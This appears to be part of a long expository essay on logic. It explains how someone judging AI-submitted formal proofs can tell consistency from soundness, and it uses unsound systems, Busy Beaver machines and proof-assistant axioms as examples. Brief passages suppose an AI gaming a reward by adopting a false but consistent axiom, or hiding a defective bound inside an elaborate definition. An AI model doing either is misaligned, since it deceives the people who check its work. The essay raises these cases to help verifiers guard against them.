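If PA is consistent, so is U. Suppose U proved a contradiction. Then one could derive a contradiction in PA from the assumption "PA is inconsistent", which would be a PA proof that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent PA has no such proof. Oxford University Press treats this as another way of stating the theorem: a consistent system stays consistent when one adds the claim that it is inconsistent.

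This example may not convince someone who doubts that PA is consistent. Solovay (2004), in *PA is consistent*, offered U when a member of a logic mailing list asked whether a consistent theory can prove a false sentence. He added that a sceptic could replace PA with Robinson arithmetic. The argument then works in primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak system that logicians generally take as the standard for the "finitary" proofs Hilbert wanted.

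U's extra axiom amounts to the claim that the program searching for a PA proof of 0 = 0′ halts. Since PA is consistent, the program runs forever, so the axiom is a false Σ1 claim.

A user cannot expose the error by running the program, because what they see agrees with a theorem of U however long they wait. For each particular number N, the program has not halted by step N, and U proves this because a finite calculation confirms it. U also proves that the program halts. These theorems do not contradict one another, because U does not prove the general statement that the program never halts. But together they make U ω-inconsistent.

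Some structure fits all these theorems at once, because Gödel's completeness theorem, which predates his incompleteness theorems, guarantees that every consistent system of this kind is true of some structure. A structure that fits U begins with 0, 1, 2 and so on, and also contains extra "numbers" larger than all of these, which logicians call nonstandard. In that structure, the program halts at a nonstandard step. *Curious properties of free hypergraph C*-algebras* (2018) describes the same possibility for set theory, where a system may prove that a machine halts when the "number" of steps is nonstandard, and such a proof does not carry over to real machines.

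U also proves that U is inconsistent, because it proves that PA contains a contradiction, and any contradiction in PA is also one in U. So if an AI submits a proof in a formal system T that T is inconsistent, the judge learns that T is unsound, because either the theorem is false or T proves everything, including false statements. To conclude that T is inconsistent, the judge would need to see a contradiction derived in T.

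Even people who know the subject sometimes miss this. A contributor to the same mailing list wrote that, by Gödel's second theorem, PA can neither prove nor refute its own consistency. Koskensilta (2006) replied in *extensions of PA that prove "false" statements* that the theorem shows only that PA cannot prove its consistency. Whether PA can refute it depends on PA's being 1-consistent, and a consistent system without that property might wrongly prove itself inconsistent.

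### A 215-state machine that U gets wrong

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) explains that for every Π1 claim there is a Turing machine that halts only if the claim is false. One such machine, for Goldbach's conjecture, has only 25 states, and its builders verified the construction in Lean. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) mentions an earlier Goldbach machine with 4,888 states and one for the Riemann Hypothesis with 5,372. Someone later claimed to have reduced the Riemann machine to 744 states. The proof that Alpöge found with Claude implies that a correctly built Riemann machine runs forever.

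The same can be done for the consistency of set theory. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson began the search in May 2016 with a machine of 7,910 states. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that this machine runs forever, but the argument relies on a result of Harvey Friedman's that has no published proof. That same month Stefan O'Rear built much smaller machines that search directly for a contradiction in set theory and halt if they find one. By August 2025 Andrew Wade had reached 432 states. In October 2026 the record fell four times in eleven days, and the people behind the last three improvements used AI models to find the machines, to formalize them, or both. The smallest machine listed has 215 states. Vladimir Reshetnikov formalized it with Claude and released it on 21 October with a file for Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called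 Coq.

The formalization is valuable because these machines are intricate. Shawn Ligocki and Matthew House both corresponded with an author writing about the subject. Ligocki warned that minor bugs could affect all the results down to 432 states, since he believed nobody had looked into verifying them formally. House explained why O'Rear's and Wade's machines search a system weaker than ZFC, which might look like a mistake. This system lacks the axiom of choice and the axiom of regularity, which rules out such things as a set that contains itself. But if ZFC proves a contradiction, one can rewrite the proof line by line so that it refers only to a restricted class of sets. The weaker system proves the missing axioms for those sets, so it proves a contradiction too. A bug-free machine of this design therefore halts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent.

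U proves that Reshetnikov's machine, whose whole program is a table of 430 entries, halts. The machine halts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent. U proves that PA is inconsistent, and ZFC proves every theorem of PA, so U also proves that ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, the machine never halts and U's theorem is false.

This error also leads U to prove false statements about BB(215), the greatest number of steps that a 215-state machine can take before halting. For each particular N, U proves that Reshetnikov's machine is still running at step N and halts later, so U proves that BB(215) is greater than N. One such N is the true value of BB(215), so U proves that BB(215) is greater than its true value.

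### Why the false axiom adds no "never halts" theorem

U is consistent and contains Robinson arithmetic, so all its Π1 theorems are true. Kreisel made the stronger observation that PA already proves them all. In the terminology of *Doubly partially conservative sentences*, "PA is inconsistent" is Π1-conservative over PA, meaning that adding it to PA yields no new Π1 theorems.

The proof applies Gödel's second theorem to a new system. Suppose U proves Goldbach's conjecture, and let V be PA plus the axiom "Goldbach's conjecture is false".

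1. *V proves that PA is consistent.* Since U proves the conjecture, PA proves "if PA is inconsistent, then Goldbach's conjecture is true". Equivalently, PA proves "if Goldbach's conjecture is false, then PA is consistent". V has the falsity of the conjecture as an axiom.
2. *V proves that PA refutes Goldbach's conjecture.* If the conjecture has an exception, a finite calculation confirms it, and one can turn that calculation into a PA proof. PA is strong enough to prove this general fact about itself, and V's axiom supplies the exception.
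3. *V proves that V is consistent.* If V were inconsistent, then PA would prove Goldbach's conjecture, because denying it would lead to a contradiction. By step 2 PA also refutes the conjecture, so PA would be inconsistent, contrary to step 1. All this reasoning fits inside V.
4. *V is inconsistent.* By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. So PA plus the denial of Goldbach's conjecture leads to a contradiction, and therefore PA proves the conjecture.

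The argument works for any Π1 claim in place of Goldbach's conjecture. It fails at step 2 for a claim that some program halts, because the denial is that the program never halts, and PA may be unable to prove this even when it is true. The argument has to fail somewhere, because U proves that the search for a contradiction in PA halts, and PA does not prove this.

Suppose an AI system submits a proof in U that a piece of software never reaches a bad state. By Kreisel's result, a proof in PA also exists. A program that searched all PA proofs would eventually find it, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time. The judge can accept the claim without waiting for that search to finish.

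Conservativity also explains why testing helps so little against the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". *Doubly partially conservative sentences* gives an equivalent condition: adding any collection of Σ1 claims to PA, if it creates no contradiction, still doesn't let the system refute the axiom. Every completed computer run can be recorded as a Σ1 claim, so no collection of completed runs, however large, would enable PA to refute the axiom. Rejecting it requires accepting something that no finite run establishes, such as the consistency of PA.

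Sentences like U exist at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. David Guaspari proved that for every n there is a Σn sentence that PA doesn't prove and that adds no new Πn theorems to PA.

### When two systems disagree

Suppose two AI systems each prove something about the same program from their own axioms, and a checker accepts both proofs. The first system proves that the program never reveals a secret key. The second proves that the program reveals the key at some step, without identifying the step.

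If the first set of axioms is consistent and contains Robinson arithmetic, the program is safe, because the first theorem is Π1. The second AI has then proved a false Σ1 claim. More generally, if two consistent systems containing Robinson arithmetic disagree on a Π1 claim, the one that refutes it is unsound.

The diagnostic applies to U and its natural rival, PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent". *On Guaspari's problem about partially conservative sentences* (2019) compares these two systems. The rival proves that PA is consistent, which is a Π1 claim, and U refutes it, so U is the unsound one. The paper also notes that U proves every Σ1 theorem of the rival. The rival is sound and proves every true Σ1 claim, so any further halting claims that U proves are false. The rival also proves that U is consistent, so someone who accepts PA and its consistency has formal proofs that U is consistent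 and that its extra axiom is false.

In practice the judge may not be sure that either system is consistent. The judge can then ask the second AI for the step at which the program reveals the key. If the key appears when the judge runs the program to that step, the first system is inconsistent, because it proved a false Π1 claim. If the AI cannot name a step, waiting for the key to appear will not settle the question, and the judge has to assess the first system's consistency on other grounds.

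Being right in a dispute of this kind doesn't make the first system reliable in general, because it may still prove false halting claims. The diagnostic also doesn't extend to more complex claims. If one consistent system proves the twin prime conjecture and another refutes it, at least one of them is unsound, but their consistency doesn't show which. The conjecture is Π2, so the judge would need to know more, for example that the system proving it is 1-consistent.

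### An ω-consistent system with a false theorem

Requiring ω-consistency would exclude U, but not every unsound system. Let W be PA plus the axiom "PA is ω-inconsistent". The axiom is false, because PA is sound and every sound system is ω-consistent. W is nevertheless ω-consistent. Salehi (2022) proves this in *On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption* and credits the result to Rosser, who published it in 1937.

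The proof goes back to Kreisel's sentence K, which is true exactly when PA + K is ω-inconsistent. K is false, and PA + K is ω-consistent. K refers to itself, but Salehi shows that PA proves it equivalent to W's axiom that PA is ω-inconsistent. If PA is ω-inconsistent, then so is every system that contains it, including PA + K, so K is true. Conversely, if K is true, then PA + K is ω-inconsistent. K is a Σ3 claim, and adding a true Σ3 claim to an ω-consistent system never makes it ω-inconsistent, so PA must already have been ω-inconsistent. PA proves both directions, so W and PA + K have the same theorems. Since PA + K is ω-consistent, W is too.

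Adding a true Σ3 claim to an ω-consistent system leaves it ω-consistent. To prove this, let T be such a system, and let σ be a true claim of the form "there is an x such that for every y, θ(x, y)", where θ(x, y) is Σ1. Some number k makes σ true, so θ(k, n) is true for each n, and T proves each of these Σ1 claims. If we add the denial of σ to T, the enlarged system also proves that θ(k, y) fails for some y, so it is ω-inconsistent. Isaacson showed that, for any sentence, adding at least one of the sentence and its denial to an ω-consistent system leaves it ω-consistent. Since adding the denial of σ to T does not, adding σ must.

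W is much safer to use than U. An ω-consistent system proves no false Π3 claim, so if W proves that a program halts on every input, the program does. The simplest false claims W proves are Σ3, the same form as "this program halts on all but finitely many inputs". The operator of an idealised server could therefore rely on a proof in W that every request gets a reply, but not on a proof in W that only finitely many requests go unanswered.

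ω-consistency can also fail in a system that is right about nearly everything a user cares about. For any m, however large, Salehi constructs a system that proves no false Σm claim and yet is ω-inconsistent. So a judge who learns that a system is ω-inconsistent can't infer that its halting claims are false. Craig Smoryński called the notion of ω-consistency "pointless", and for a judge of proofs he is close to right.

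### Is the distinction idle?

One objection is that nobody works in U or W. Mathematicians use PA, ZFC or Lean, and hardly anyone who believes these systems are consistent suspects that they prove false halting claims. The objection is fair when an AI's proof uses only familiar axioms. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, checked all 175,187 modules of the Riemann proof and confirmed that its five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Someone who believes PA is consistent because its axioms are true of the natural numbers also has that reason to believe it is sound.

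But people also give other reasons for believing that a system is consistent, and these may not show that it is sound. One is that nobody has found a contradiction in PA or ZFC despite generations of use. Nobody would have found one in U either, because U is consistent exactly when PA is. Some logicians have called consistency a "piddling condition" because, on its own, it never rules out false theorems about ordinary numbers.

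*Is set theory indispensable?* (2009) argues that philosophers who defend ZFC without believing that sets exist need more than its consistency. Even certainty that ZFC is consistent would not establish that the halting claims it proves are true, because if ZFC is consistent, so is ZFC plus "ZFC is inconsistent", which proves a false halting claim. The philosopher Penelope Maddy has described the qualities that lead set theorists to favour particular axioms, but according to the paper, these qualities generally have no bearing on whether halting claims are true. Whether a given program halts has a definite answer, so a defence of ZFC that doesn't address the truth of its halting claims leaves out something its users need.

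Even ZFC's soundness is open to some doubt. *Curious properties of free hypergraph C*-algebras* cites an argument that ZFC might prove that some machine halts when it does so only after a nonstandard number of steps, which means it never actually halts. Nobody has exhibited a false halting theorem of ZFC, so the argument leaves the question open but gives little reason to abandon set theory.

The distinction matters more when an AI system chooses the axioms. Lean lets an author declare any statement as an axiom, which is why Sutherland's check was worth making. If a developer rewarded an AI for settling open questions and penalised it only when someone derived a contradiction from its axioms, the axiom "PA is inconsistent" would score well. It settles questions that PA leaves open, and if PA is consistent, no one will ever derive a contradiction from it.

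A false axiom can also look more harmless than that. Salehi gives the example of denying a case of induction. Under such an axiom, 0 has some property and the property passes from each number to the next, yet some number lacks it. This axiom can be consistent with an arithmetic too weak to prove that case of induction. For example, Robinson arithmetic remains consistent if we add the false axiom that 0 + x = x fails for some number x. An AI that accepted this axiom would never find a counterexample to it.

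Adding the axiom "this system is consistent" to a consistent system, so that it trusts itself, can make it inconsistent, as a work published by Oxford University Press shows. U already proves "U is inconsistent", so adding the true claim "U is consistent" creates a contradiction, whereas adding the false claim "U is inconsistent" does not. An AI that routinely added the consistency of its own axioms would turn U, whose Π1 theorems are all true, into a system that proves everything. Researchers have also deliberately built unsound systems so that an agent can trust the proofs of its successors.

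### What a user may act on

Someone who knows only that a system is consistent and contains Robinson arithmetic can trust its proofs that something *never* happens. If U proves that, in a correct model of a chemical plant, the controller never opens a certain valve while the pressure is above a limit, the engineers can rely on that result. Even if the proof uses the false axiom that the search for a contradiction in PA halts, the Π1 theorem it proves is still true.

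A user cannot safely act on a proof in U that something will *eventually* happen. Suppose U proves that a program copying an archive will finish, and the owner deletes the originals because of that proof. The program may run forever, and the owner will get no warning from U, since the theorem is compatible with any length of wait. Similarly, a proof in U that a program has a security flaw does not show that the flaw exists. Until someone produces an input that triggers it, the owner has no good reason to withdraw the program.

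False halting claims become more dangerous when they are combined with theorems from other systems. Suppose a database contains "the search for a contradiction in PA halts", proved in U, and "PA is consistent", proved in ZFC. These contradict each other, so the database implies every statement, including false claims of safety. A user who collects theorems from many systems, knowing only that each is consistent and contains Robinson arithmetic, should therefore import only their Π1 theorems. Those theorems are all true, so they cannot contradict one another, even if the systems that proved them do.

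## Restating a claim so that less has to be trusted

A proof that a program halts is weak evidence that it does if the judge knows only that the AI's formal system is consistent. The AI can often reduce what the judge has to assume about the system by supplying the number of steps the program takes, an upper limit on that number, or a proof from fewer axioms.

### Asking for the witness

A Σ1 claim is a claim that some number passes a check, so the judge can ask for the number. If an AI claims that a 300-digit number is not prime, it can supply a factor, and the judge can check it by dividing. If it claims that a program leaks a password, it can supply the input and the step at which the password appears. Once the check succeeds, it no longer matters whether the AI's axioms were sound or even consistent. The judge relies only on the computer that ran the check and on having tested the right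 program.

If a system containing Robinson arithmetic proves that a particular number is a witness, and the number fails the check, the system is inconsistent, because it also proves the result of the failed calculation. U, the system that adds the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA, never fails a check in this way. It proves that the search for a contradiction in PA halts, but it does not prove of any particular step that the search halts there, so no AI working in U could produce the step, however capable it was.

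### Asking for a bound

Some witnesses are too large to test. The record-holding six-state Turing machine halts after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps, which is more than any computer could run. Here 2↑↑b is a tower of b twos, each the exponent of the one below it, and 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of twos whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 twos.

A proof that "this machine halts within N steps" can be trusted as long as the proof system is consistent, however large N is. A finite calculation would settle the claim, and a consistent system containing Robinson arithmetic cannot prove a false claim of this kind, even when the calculation is too long for anyone to carry out.

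*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* reports that volunteers proved in Coq that the six-state record holder halts, then used the verified rules from that proof to estimate its number of steps by hand. Their figure is a lower bound, because the contest is to find the machine that runs longest before halting. Anyone who doubts the halting proof would need a proof of an upper bound on the number of steps.

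There is a catch in how the proof refers to N. Ordinary notation for addition and multiplication has no short expression for a number like 2↑↑↑5, so a proof has to describe the number as the value of some function f at some input k. "The machine halts within f(k) steps" can then mean two things:

- *There is a y such that f(k) = y and the machine halts within y steps.* This is still a Σ1 claim, so consistency alone doesn't make it true.
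- *For every y, if f(k) = y, then the machine halts within y steps.* If a program can check whether f(k) = y, this is a Π1 claim, and a consistent system that proves it is right. But the claim is trivially true if f(k) has no value.

The judge must therefore know, without relying on the doubtful system, that f(k) has a value. For example, let f(0) be the number of steps that the search for a contradiction in PA takes to halt. U proves that the search halts within f(0) steps, but the search never halts, so f(0) has no value and the bound is useless. An AI could hide the same defect in a long definition that looks respectable.

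The arrow functions don't have this difficulty. Each tower is 2 raised to the power of the tower one storey shorter, so each value exists if the previous one does, and by induction they all exist. Logicians extend this idea in the *fast-growing hierarchy*. It starts with f₀(n) = n + 1, and each later function applies the previous one n times, starting from n, so f₁(n) = 2n and f₂(n) = n · 2ⁿ. The function f_ω(n) = fₙ(n) eventually outgrows every function with a finite subscript, and the construction continues with larger infinite subscripts. PA proves that every function below a level called ε₀ has a value for every input. A judge who accepts PA's axioms as true can therefore use a bound from any of those levels, even if the bound was proved in a much stranger system.

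A program must also be able to calculate the bound. BB(215), the greatest number of steps a 215-state machine can take before halting, exists, but "this 215-state machine halts within BB(215) steps" means only that the machine halts. U proves this statement about Reshetnikov's machine, which never halts if set theory is consistent. No finite calculation contradicts U, because no finite calculation establishes the value of BB(215).

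### Naming the counterexample

The claim that the Collatz conjecture is false is Σ2. Trusting a proof of it that names no counterexample requires more of the system than 1-consistency. But the claim that a particular number never reaches 1 is Π1, so trusting a proof of it requires only consistency. If that number's sequence returns to an earlier value without having reached 1, it will repeat forever, and the judge can confirm this without a proof by following the sequence. Only a sequence that never repeats needs a proof. When a false disproof of the conjecture appeared in July 2026, it would have been sensible to ask for the starting number.

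The AI has to give the number itself, or a way to calculate it. A description such as "the smallest number that never reaches 1" isn't enough, because it refers to nothing if the conjecture is true.

The same request works when the object is an algorithm. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula of a certain simple kind. According to the exponential time hypothesis, the time needed to solve it in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that on 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each said one of their models had disproved the hypothesis.

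If no algorithm is named, the denial of the hypothesis is a Π3 claim: for every exponential rate of growth, there is an algorithm and a constant such that, for every formula, the algorithm answers correctly within the time that the rate and constant allow. But OpenAI presented a specific algorithm, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reported. If its time limit is stated with all the constants filled in, the main claim is that the algorithm answers every formula correctly within that limit. This claim is Π1, because a program can test any one formula by running the algorithm and comparing its answer with the result of trying every combination of values. It remains to show that the limit grows more slowly than every exponential function, which should be routine once the limit is written out.

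Root.cz reported that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof establishes a slightly weaker limit than the published article, but one still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. A judge who relies on the Lean proof should therefore quote the weaker limit. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, were helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, another specialist in the field.

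### The fifth Busy Beaver value in two parts

A claim is often easier to judge when it is split into parts. In *At the Limits of Computability*, Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) explain that showing BB(n) = B requires an n-state machine that stops at exactly step B and a proof that no other n-state machine stops later.

BB(5), the value for five states, is 47,176,870, and the lower bound needs no proof. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the champion machine in 1989. Its program is a table of ten entries, and it halts when it reaches the one blank entry. Anyone can write a short program to run the machine and count its steps, including the halting step. Even someone who doesn't trust Coq can therefore be sure that BB(5) is at least 47,176,870.

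The second part is that no five-state machine halts after step 47,176,870. A program can check this for any given machine and step, so the claim is Π1, and trusting a proof of it requires only that the proof system be consistent. The same is true of every upper limit on a Busy Beaver number. U cannot prove a false upper limit, even though it proves that BB(215) is larger than it really is.

The second part depends little on the axioms but was much harder to prove. In his 1983 proof that BB(4) is 107, Allen Brady ruled out the last few machines by studying long printouts of their behaviour until he was satisfied that none would stop. The Coq project has since confirmed his value.

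There are about 16.7 trillion possible tables for a five-state machine. The Coq proof avoids most of them by starting from an empty table, running the machine until it needs a missing entry, and then branching into every way of filling that entry. It also treats tables as the same if they differ only in the names of the states or in swapping left and right. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

Of these, 48,379,894 halt, and the proof runs them to confirm that none runs longer than the champion. The other 133,005,895 run forever. For 126,994,099 of them, a program that the volunteers had proved correct found a loop, in which the machine repeats an earlier pattern either in the same place or further along its tape. For nearly all the rest, the proof uses a set of configurations (the machine's state, its position and the contents of its tape). The set must contain the starting configuration and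 no halting configuration, and no step may lead out of it. Membership in the set is therefore an invariant, and the machine never halts.

Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps. The Coq proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long.

| Part of the claim | Form | Evidence | What the judge must assume about Coq's system |
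|---|---|---|---|
| The champion halts at step 47,176,870 | Σ1, with a witness | A run of the machine | Nothing |
| The other halting machines on the list stop no later | Finite calculation | Runs inside Coq, which anyone can repeat outside it | Nothing, after repeating the runs |
| 133,005,895 machines on the list never halt | Π1 | Loops, closed sets and individual proofs | Consistency |
| The list omits no machine that could beat the champion | Π1 | A proof that the branching covers every case | Consistency |

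For 40 of the machines that never halt, the volunteers supplied a description of the set, so Coq only had to verify that the set had the required properties. How the description was found doesn't matter, so an unreliable AI could have suggested it. Such a description, called a *certificate*, does for a "never halts" claim what a witness does for a "halts" claim. A judge who distrusts Coq could write a separate program to check the certificate, and would then rely only on the simple argument that a machine cannot leave a set if no step leads out of it.

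Certificates cannot replace proofs in every case. Suppose one fixed program could recognise a valid certificate for every machine that never halts. We could then find out whether a given machine halts by running it while trying every possible certificate, since eventually either the machine would stop or a certificate would pass. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

### Shortcuts that keep the step count

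The sixth Busy Beaver value is still unknown, and a machine called Antihydra is one reason. After 11 steps its configuration can be summarised by the pair of numbers (0, 4), and from then on it follows these rules:

- (a, 2b) becomes (a + 2, 3b + 2).
- (a, 2b + 1) becomes (a − 1, 3b + 3) if a is at least 1.
- (0, 2b + 1) leads to a halt.

The sequence begins (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36). Nobody has proved whether it ever reaches a pair that leads to a halt. A probabilistic estimate puts the chance below 1 in 10^200,000,000, but this isn't a proof because it treats the sequence as if it were random.

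Each use of a rule replaces many steps of the machine. Dos Santos and colleagues used Google's Gemini models to find similar rules for eleven other six-state machines and to prove them in Lean. They proved that each machine halts exactly when the sequence given by its rules reaches a halting case. It is still unknown whether any of these machines halts.

A judge using such rules should ask for the number of steps each one skips. The first Antihydra rule takes exactly 2a + 3b² + 12b + 11 steps. With this number included, the rule is Π1, because for any a and b a program can run the machine for that many steps and inspect the result. Without a number, the claim would be only that the machine eventually gets from one pair to the next, which is Π2, and trusting it would require 1-consistency.

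If someone followed a set of rules with step counts and reached a halt, the judge could conclude that the machine halts, assuming only that the system used to prove the rules is consistent. This would hold even if the original run was far too long to repeat.

### Asking for a proof from weaker axioms

When the AI has no witness or bound to offer, the judge can ask for a proof in a weaker system. If every theorem of one system is also a theorem of another, the first is 1-consistent whenever the second is, but the reverse may fail. The judge therefore has to assume less to trust a proof in PA that a program halts on every input than to trust a proof in ZFC.

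For some axioms, a general theorem guarantees that such a proof exists. ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice, which says that, given any collection of non-empty sets, one can pick an element from each of them at once. In 1938 Gödel showed how to define within ZF the constructible universe, or L, which contains only sets that can be built up in stages by explicit definitions. ZF proves that all its own axioms hold in L, and that the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis hold there too.

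Suppose an AI uses choice and the continuum hypothesis to prove that a certain program halts.

1. Rewrite every line of the proof so that "for every set" means "for every set in L", and "there is a set" means "there is a set in L".
2. Each axiom used in the proof has now become a theorem of ZF, so the rewritten proof can be completed in ZF. Its conclusion is that the program halts, as judged within L.
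3. L contains exactly the same natural numbers as the full universe of sets, with the same addition and multiplication. ZF proves this, so it also proves that the program halts.

The argument works for every sentence of arithmetic, however many quantifiers it has. Logicians say that ZFC plus the continuum hypothesis is *conservative* over ZF for arithmetic. A judge who believes that ZF is 1-consistent can therefore accept the halting claim without any opinion about choice or the continuum hypothesis. The judge only needs to know that the rewritten proof exists, not to see it.

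This result doesn't automatically apply to other systems or other axioms. Lean has an axiom also called choice, but Lean's library uses it to derive the law that every statement is either true or false, which ZF already has as part of its logic. Gödel's theorem therefore gives no direct reason to disregard Lean's axiom. The theorem also doesn't extend to large cardinal axioms, which assert that certain enormous sets exist. Even a modest one proves that ZFC is consistent, a statement of arithmetic that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove.

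Conservation results also exist for much weaker systems. In the 1970s Harvey Friedman studied a system now called WKL₀, which can prove many of the standard theorems about continuous functions. He showed that primitive recursive arithmetic proves every Π2 theorem of WKL₀. So a proof in WKL₀ that a program halts on every input requires no more trust than a proof by Hilbert's finitary methods.

A proof may also use an axiom only for convenience, as the Busy Beaver proof does. It adds one axiom to Coq's basic logic, that two functions are equal if they give the same value for every input. According to *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, the proof could do without this axiom but would become needlessly complicated. If an axiom were more doubtful, a judge might well ask the AI for a proof that avoids it, even a more complicated one.

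### Extracting programs and bounds from proofs

A proof that a witness exists sometimes contains a method for finding it. A proof is *constructive* if it never assumes that a statement must be true or false without showing which. If a constructive proof in arithmetic shows that for every x there is a y that passes some check, one can extract a program from it that calculates such a y from x. The judge can then run the program on the inputs that matter and check each answer, without trusting the proof or the extraction.

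The Busy Beaver volunteers used Coq's automatic program extraction to translate their verified algorithms into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, and added commands to print the results. The program listed all 181,385,789 machines and whether each one halts. From this list, the volunteers calculated that a halting five-state machine can leave at most 4,098 ones on its tape. Coq had not proved this figure, so they had three people reproduce the calculation independently. Anyone who accepts the figure is trusting the translation and the added code as well as Coq.

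Most mathematicians do not restrict themselves to constructive proofs, but Kreisel showed that whenever PA proves a Π2 claim, the constructive version of PA proves it too. So one can extract a program even if the original proof was not constructive.

If PA proves that a program halts on every input, one can also extract from the proof a function f, from below level ε₀ of the fast-growing hierarchy, and a constant c such that the program halts within f(x + c) steps on any input x. The AI can then submit a proof of this bound. To accept it, the judge needs only a consistent system and independent grounds for believing that f always has a value.

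PA cannot prove that some programs halt on every input, even though they do. One example is a program that searches for the smallest N that satisfies the Paris–Harrington principle for given inputs. PA cannot prove that it always halts because N eventually outgrows every function below level ε₀. An AI would need stronger axioms to prove this, and any bound it gave would come from a function that PA cannot prove is defined for every input.

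Extraction can fail for claims more complex than Π2. PA proves that for every program there is a number that is 1 if the program halts and 0 if it never does. The proof uses only the rule that a program either halts or doesn't. No method could turn this proof into a program that calculates the number, because that program would solve the halting problem.

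## Reasons to believe that a system is consistent or 1-consistent

If an AI cannot supply a witness or a usable bound, the judge has to rely on the formal system and needs outside evidence for trusting it. The first step is to identify the system. The name of the proof assistant helps, because different assistants build in theories of very different strength, but it is not enough, because users can add axioms.

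### Lean's theory and inaccessible cardinals

In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) ask whether a mathematician who accepts ZFC and *inaccessible cardinals* should be convinced of the twin prime conjecture if Lean accepts a proof of it. Inaccessible cardinals are infinite sizes too large for the operations of ZFC to reach from below. If one exists, the sets built in fewer stages than its size form a structure in which every axiom of ZFC holds. Lean needs something similar because it arranges its types in an infinite series of universes, each belonging to the next.

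In 2019 Mario Carneiro interpreted Lean's theory in set theory. Each type becomes a set, and each object of that type becomes a member of the set. The lowest universe contains propositions, and each higher one becomes the collection of all sets below some inaccessible cardinal. A true proposition becomes a set with one member, and a false one becomes the empty set. A Lean proof of a contradiction would therefore give a member of the empty set, which is impossible if the set theory is consistent. Any single proof uses only finitely many universes, so *Lean4Lean*, a paper about a Lean checker written in Lean, gives the assumption as ZFC plus "there are n inaccessible cardinals" for each number n. The rest of this section calls that theory "ZFC with inaccessibles".

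Carneiro's result covers Lean's Π1 theorems, which need only consistency. It does not by itself cover the twin prime conjecture, which is Π2. ZFC and ZFC plus "ZFC is inconsistent" are each consistent if the other is, as Bresolin and Mamino point out, but nobody should believe a halting claim because the second proves it. Jason Rute, a trained logician, raised the same worry about Lean on its forum in *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?* (2025). He had taken the answer to be yes and had begun to doubt it. He and others then sketched an argument, and Bresolin and Mamino published a full proof ten months later. From Lean to set theory, it runs as follows:

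1. Carneiro's interpretation turns the Lean proof into a proof, in ZFC with inaccessibles, that the twin prime conjecture holds in the set-theoretic version of Lean's world.
2. In that world, Lean's type of natural numbers is a set. ZFC proves that this set corresponds one to one with the ordinary natural numbers, with the same addition and multiplication.
3. Therefore ZFC with inaccessibles proves the conjecture about the ordinary natural numbers.

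The argument works for every sentence of arithmetic. If Lean proved a false Σ1 claim, ZFC with inaccessibles would prove it too, so Lean is 1-consistent if that set theory is. Bresolin and Mamino also prove the converse, that Lean proves every arithmetical theorem of that set theory. They extend both results to statements about sets of natural numbers.

Step 2 is essential. Lean can also construct a model of ZFC plus "ZFC is inconsistent", whose "natural numbers" include nonstandard ones. Translating arithmetic into Lean through that model would produce false theorems about which programs halt.

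The result identifies what someone judging a Lean proof assumes, but it doesn't weaken that assumption. Many Lean proofs probably don't need inaccessible cardinals, but removing them automatically seems hard because universes occur throughout Lean's theory. The result also covers only the theory, and the program that implements it can still have faults.

### Rocq, HOL and Metamath

Rocq's type theory resembles Lean's, but it includes the axiom of choice and the law of excluded middle (every statement is true or false) only if the user adds them. Lee and Werner (2011), in *Proof-irrelevant model of CC with predicative induction and judgmental equality*, modelled a closely related theory using infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, and said it was unclear whether their construction needs them. A participant in the forum thread *Does proof of coq consistency need axiom of choice?* quotes a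 later thesis whose writer could not see how Lee and Werner's proof avoids the axiom of choice. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026) reports that a type theory of this kind, with excluded middle but without choice, is strong enough to prove ZF consistent.

Other type theories are much weaker. *Proof Theory of Constructive Systems* (2016) equates the strength of Martin-Löf type theory, which some other proof assistants draw on, with that of a set theory far weaker than ZFC. A judge can therefore infer little about what they must assume just from knowing that a system is based on type theory.

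HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL use higher-order logic, which is weaker than ZFC and can be proved consistent in ZFC. A translator by Krauss and Schropp converts Isabelle/HOL proofs into set-theoretic ones, and Bresolin and Mamino suggest that someone could build a similar translator for Lean. Each Metamath file lists its own axioms. Metamath's main library uses ZFC, with a stronger axiom in a few places.

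### The regress

Just as ZFC proves that PA is consistent, ZFC plus one inaccessible cardinal proves that ZFC is consistent, because the sets of rank below that cardinal satisfy the axioms of ZFC. In the same way, ZFC plus two inaccessibles proves the consistency of ZFC plus one. Lean proves the consistency of ZFC plus any particular finite number of inaccessibles. But if Lean is consistent, it cannot prove that all these theories combined are consistent, because Lean's own consistency would follow. Someone who doubts one of these theories therefore has to assume more than that theory to accept the proof that it is consistent.

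In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in a different way, using very elementary arithmetic plus one principle that PA cannot prove. The principle amounts to saying that certain descending sequences of ordinals below ε₀ always end. His system lacks most of PA's induction, so it isn't simply stronger than PA. But a sceptic still has to accept the new principle, so the proof doesn't end the regress.

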